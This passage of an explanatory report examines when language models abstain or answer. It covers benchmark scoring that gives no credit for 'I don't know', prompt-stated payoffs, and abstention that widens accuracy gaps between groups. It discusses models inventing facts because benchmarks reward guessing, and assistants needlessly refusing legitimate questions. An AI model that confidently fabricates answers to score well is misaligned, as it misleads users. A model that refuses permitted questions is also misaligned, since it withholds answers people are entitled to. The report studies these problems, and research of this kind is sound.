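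The wording of an answer gives users little warning that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), about three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably", so a user who believed every unhedged answer would accept most of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing.

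None of this shows how often people come to harm, because the journalists judged the answers and did not follow anyone who acted on them. A developer therefore still has to estimate $\lambda$.

### Why systems guess

Standard tests of language models set $\lambda$ to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained invented facts.

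When mistakes and abstentions both score zero, the best policy is always to guess. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, knows 60 of the answers, and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It scores 70 on average if it guesses on those 40, and 60 if it abstains. With a penalty of 1.5 points for each mistake, guessing produces an average of 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 25, while abstaining still scores 60.

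Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers tune their models to do well on these tests, which keeps the models guessing. They argue that the errors first arise because a model cannot work out arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Better scoring would remove the reward for making up such facts, though the model still would not know them.

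"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake, with zero for "I don't know". This inverts the cost rule by deriving the penalty from the confidence threshold. A target of 0.6 gives a penalty of 1.5, and a target of 0.9 gives 9. For a target of 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The paper favors changing the main benchmarks over adding new hallucination tests, because on the tests developers care about most, a model that abstains sensibly would still score lower than one that guesses.

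The proposal depends on models learning to respond to the penalty, and they may not. In the training experiments described earlier, changing the reward for abstaining made little difference to how often TruthRL's models answered. A larger scoring penalty might have as little effect unless training methods also improve.

### Stating the rewards in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt, not the model. They asked for a confidence score with each answer and stated the payoffs: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only if it is at least 70% likely to be right. They also included five principles in the prompt, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

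Whenever a model abstained, the team asked it again and required a best guess. The guess shows whether abstaining prevented an error or withheld a right answer, which a count of refusals cannot show.

The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. The confidence cut-off withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence, keeping the same coverage as I-CALM. The last two columns apply the cost rule to the published figures, in points per 100 questions.

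| Method | Coverage | Risk | Right answers withheld | Score if a mistake costs 0.5 | Score if a mistake costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 1% | 19 | −32 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 53% | 19 | 13 |
| Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 18% | 29 | 11 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% | 26 | 6 |

I-CALM cut the risk from 53% to 36%, but a simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better on this model. I-CALM did clearly better on Llama 3 8B, with a risk of 51.5% against 57.1% at the same coverage. The effect of the plain instruction to admit uncertainty varied widely by model, as Llama abstained on 99.8% of questions while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%.

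The best method depends on the penalty for a mistake. At a penalty of 1.5, GPT-5 mini scores highest with the plain instruction, even though it withholds more than half of the right answers. At 0.5, the plain instruction does no better than answering nearly everything.

Removing the payoffs from the prompt raised coverage to 76% and risk to 43%. Removing the principles raised coverage to 68% and risk to 42%. Removing the confidence score lowered coverage to 25%, as the model began to withhold good answers along with bad ones.

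GPT-5 mini did not maximise its score when deciding whether to answer. In a test of extreme values, raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100 left the risk at about 42%, but raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered it to 28.5%. With a reward of 40, abstaining scores more than a right answer, so a model that maximised its score would never answer. GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the right answers it could give.

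This complicates Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which varies the penalty for wrong answers and scores "I don't know" as zero. In theory, varying the credit for abstaining instead should make no difference. Payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining lead to the same decisions as payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.6, because adding a constant to all three or rescaling them doesn't change which option is best. If models respond more to credit for abstaining than to penalties for mistakes, the second version may work better, at least in prompts. Zong and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't show how either version would work in training.

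### What users lose

The most direct harm of abstaining is the loss of right answers. Under MaxProb, the 2020 system had the right answer to nearly two thirds of the SQuAD questions it refused. A developer who looks only at the risk of the displayed answers will miss this loss.

How much such a loss matters depends on what the user does next. A search engine that drops its highlighted answer still shows a list of links, so the user loses a few seconds. Someone who gets only "I don't know" from an assistant may find a good source, give up, or ask a less careful system that always answers and may give them a wrong answer. This last risk seems serious when competing assistants almost never refuse, but the studies described here count refusals without tracking what users do afterward.

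Journalists count needless refusals as a failure. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the news study lists "refusal to answer legitimate news questions" among the faults of AI assistants, alongside an over-confident tone.

### When abstention widens gaps between groups

Abstaining can raise a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples and fails for the rest. One dataset contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors usually treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated.

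On every dataset, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing. On MultiNLI, where the model decides how two sentences relate and can be misled by words such as "not", reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, the worst group's accuracy fell.

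Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes every answer with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. What remains are the confident right answers on one side and the confident errors on the other:

$$\text{accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{margin} \geq \tau)}{P(\text{margin} \geq \tau) + P(\text{margin} \leq -\tau)}$$

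If most of a group's confident answers are wrong, raising the confidence threshold leaves a larger share of wrong answers among those the system still gives. For a broad class of symmetric distributions, a group's accuracy provably rises with the threshold if it is at least 50% before any abstention, and falls if it is lower.

In an invented example, three groups have margins that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1, 0.25 and −0.25. The first group makes up 80% of the inputs and the others 10% each. The threshold is 1.

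| Group | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Small group A | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Small group B | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Everyone | 77% | 89% | 48% |

The overall figures look good, but group B gets fewer answers than the large group, and two thirds of the answers it gets are wrong. Jones and colleagues compare each real system with a hypothetical one that gives as many right answers and as many wrong answers overall but spreads its abstentions evenly over the groups. In this example, such a system would raise group B's accuracy to 62%. The real systems did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst-served groups.

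The 2020 reading experiment did not follow this pattern. If familiar and unfamiliar questions count as two groups, abstaining with MaxProb narrowed the accuracy gap from 42 points to 34 at the 80% target and 26 at the 90% target, although accuracy on the unfamiliar questions started well below 50%. MaxProb was too high on the unfamiliar questions, but it still tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so the margins on these questions cannot have been symmetric. Coverage was unequal, however, as the system answered familiar questions about twice as often as unfamiliar ones at the 90% target.

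Abstention rates do not always differ between groups of people. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. At a setting meant to withhold 20% of predictions, the models withheld between 19% and 22% for female students, male students and students of unspecified gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper does not count this as unfair, because the predictions for older students were also harder, but a user who gets no answer may disagree.

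### Remedies and their limits

Jones and colleagues got the best results by making the base model's accuracy more equal across groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Models trained this way had similar accuracy in every group before abstaining, and abstention then improved accuracy in all of them, though small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires a group label for every training example. Developers cannot supply those labels if they don't know which users the model fails, or if they didn't foresee the domain.

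Separate thresholds for each group can limit every group's error rate, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* warns that groups with high error rates will then receive fewer answers. Equal error rates and equal coverage are different goals. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a single threshold gives every group the same coverage, whatever the threshold's value, only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. This independence would be undesirable for unfamiliar questions, because the score should be lower where the model makes more mistakes.

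*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) uses a different reason for abstaining. Its method makes yes-or-no predictions about subgroups and abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both a consistent "yes" and a consistent "no". A small subgroup therefore doesn't lose service just because there is little data about it. However, the system may answer based on little evidence, which confidence thresholds are meant to prevent.

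### What can follow an abstention

An abstention does less harm if something useful happens next. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) trained a very small BERT model on SQuAD and let it try again on the questions it had refused, both in SQuAD and in ten other datasets.

One method rewrites the question in ten ways and averages the model's confidence in each candidate answer. Another uses a second model, trained on the first model's right and wrong answers to SQuAD questions, to re-examine the top ten candidates. With either method, the system abstains again if its confidence is still too low.

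Answering more questions usually raises risk, so the fair comparison for the re-examination method is a system that reaches the same coverage by lowering its threshold. The table shows the re-examination method with the threshold at 0.6.

| Dataset | Coverage before | Coverage after | Risk after | Risk from lowering the threshold instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 56.2% | 63.7% | 19.2% | 20.2% |
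| HotpotQA | 58.2% | 64.4% | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| Natural Questions | 47.9% | 53.2% | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| TriviaQA | 55.1% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 58.0% |

The gains are real but small. Varshney and Baral report total improvements of up to 24.23, but that figure is the sum of the differences at about 50 thresholds, so even the dataset with the largest gain improved by less than half a point per threshold on average.

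The second model rarely found a better answer. With the threshold at 0.5, the system refused 3,411 SQuAD questions, then answered 1,110 of them on a second try. It changed its answer on only 186 of those, which raised the number of right answers among the 186 from 87 to 116. For the other 924, it gave its original answer with more confidence, which is close to what a calibrator does.

Rephrasing had almost no effect on SQuAD, but it did better than re-examination on six of the ten unfamiliar datasets, including TriviaQA and SearchQA. This makes sense because re-examination's second model had learned only from errors on SQuAD, while rephrasing needs no training on the model's errors. On two other datasets, rephrasing gave worse results than lowering the threshold would have.

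Replacing each abstention with two answers for a user to choose between produced a larger gain. With the threshold at 0.8, this lowered the risk from 34.2% to 26.3% on SQuAD and from 68.1% to 62.5% on TriviaQA, with every question answered. But the experiment involved no real users, and it counted a question as right if either answer was right, which assumes that users always recognise the better answer. Real users would sometimes choose wrongly, and they might not realise that both answers could be wrong.

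Passing the question to a stronger model or to a person avoids that problem, but the replacement also makes mistakes and costs money. The cost rule can include both. If the replacement is right with probability $q$ and costs $h$ to use, the value of abstaining is

$$v = q - (1-q)\lambda - h$$

With $\lambda$ at 1.5 and $h$ at 0.3, an expert who is right 90% of the time gives a $v$ of 0.45, and the system should answer alone only if its chance of being right is above 78%. If the expert is right only 70% of the time, $v$ falls to −0.05 and the threshold to 58%. To choose a good threshold, a developer therefore needs to know how accurate the replacement is on the questions the system passes on, which are likely to be harder than average.

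Inequality can also persist when a system hands questions to people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) studies systems that hide an uncertain prediction and leave the decision to a person. It argues that this kind of abstention can amplify existing disparities when the model is most uncertain about under-represented groups. Members of those groups would get human decisions more often than everyone else. That could be an advantage if the people deciding are careful and have time, but if they are overworked or biased, most of the harm would fall on those groups.
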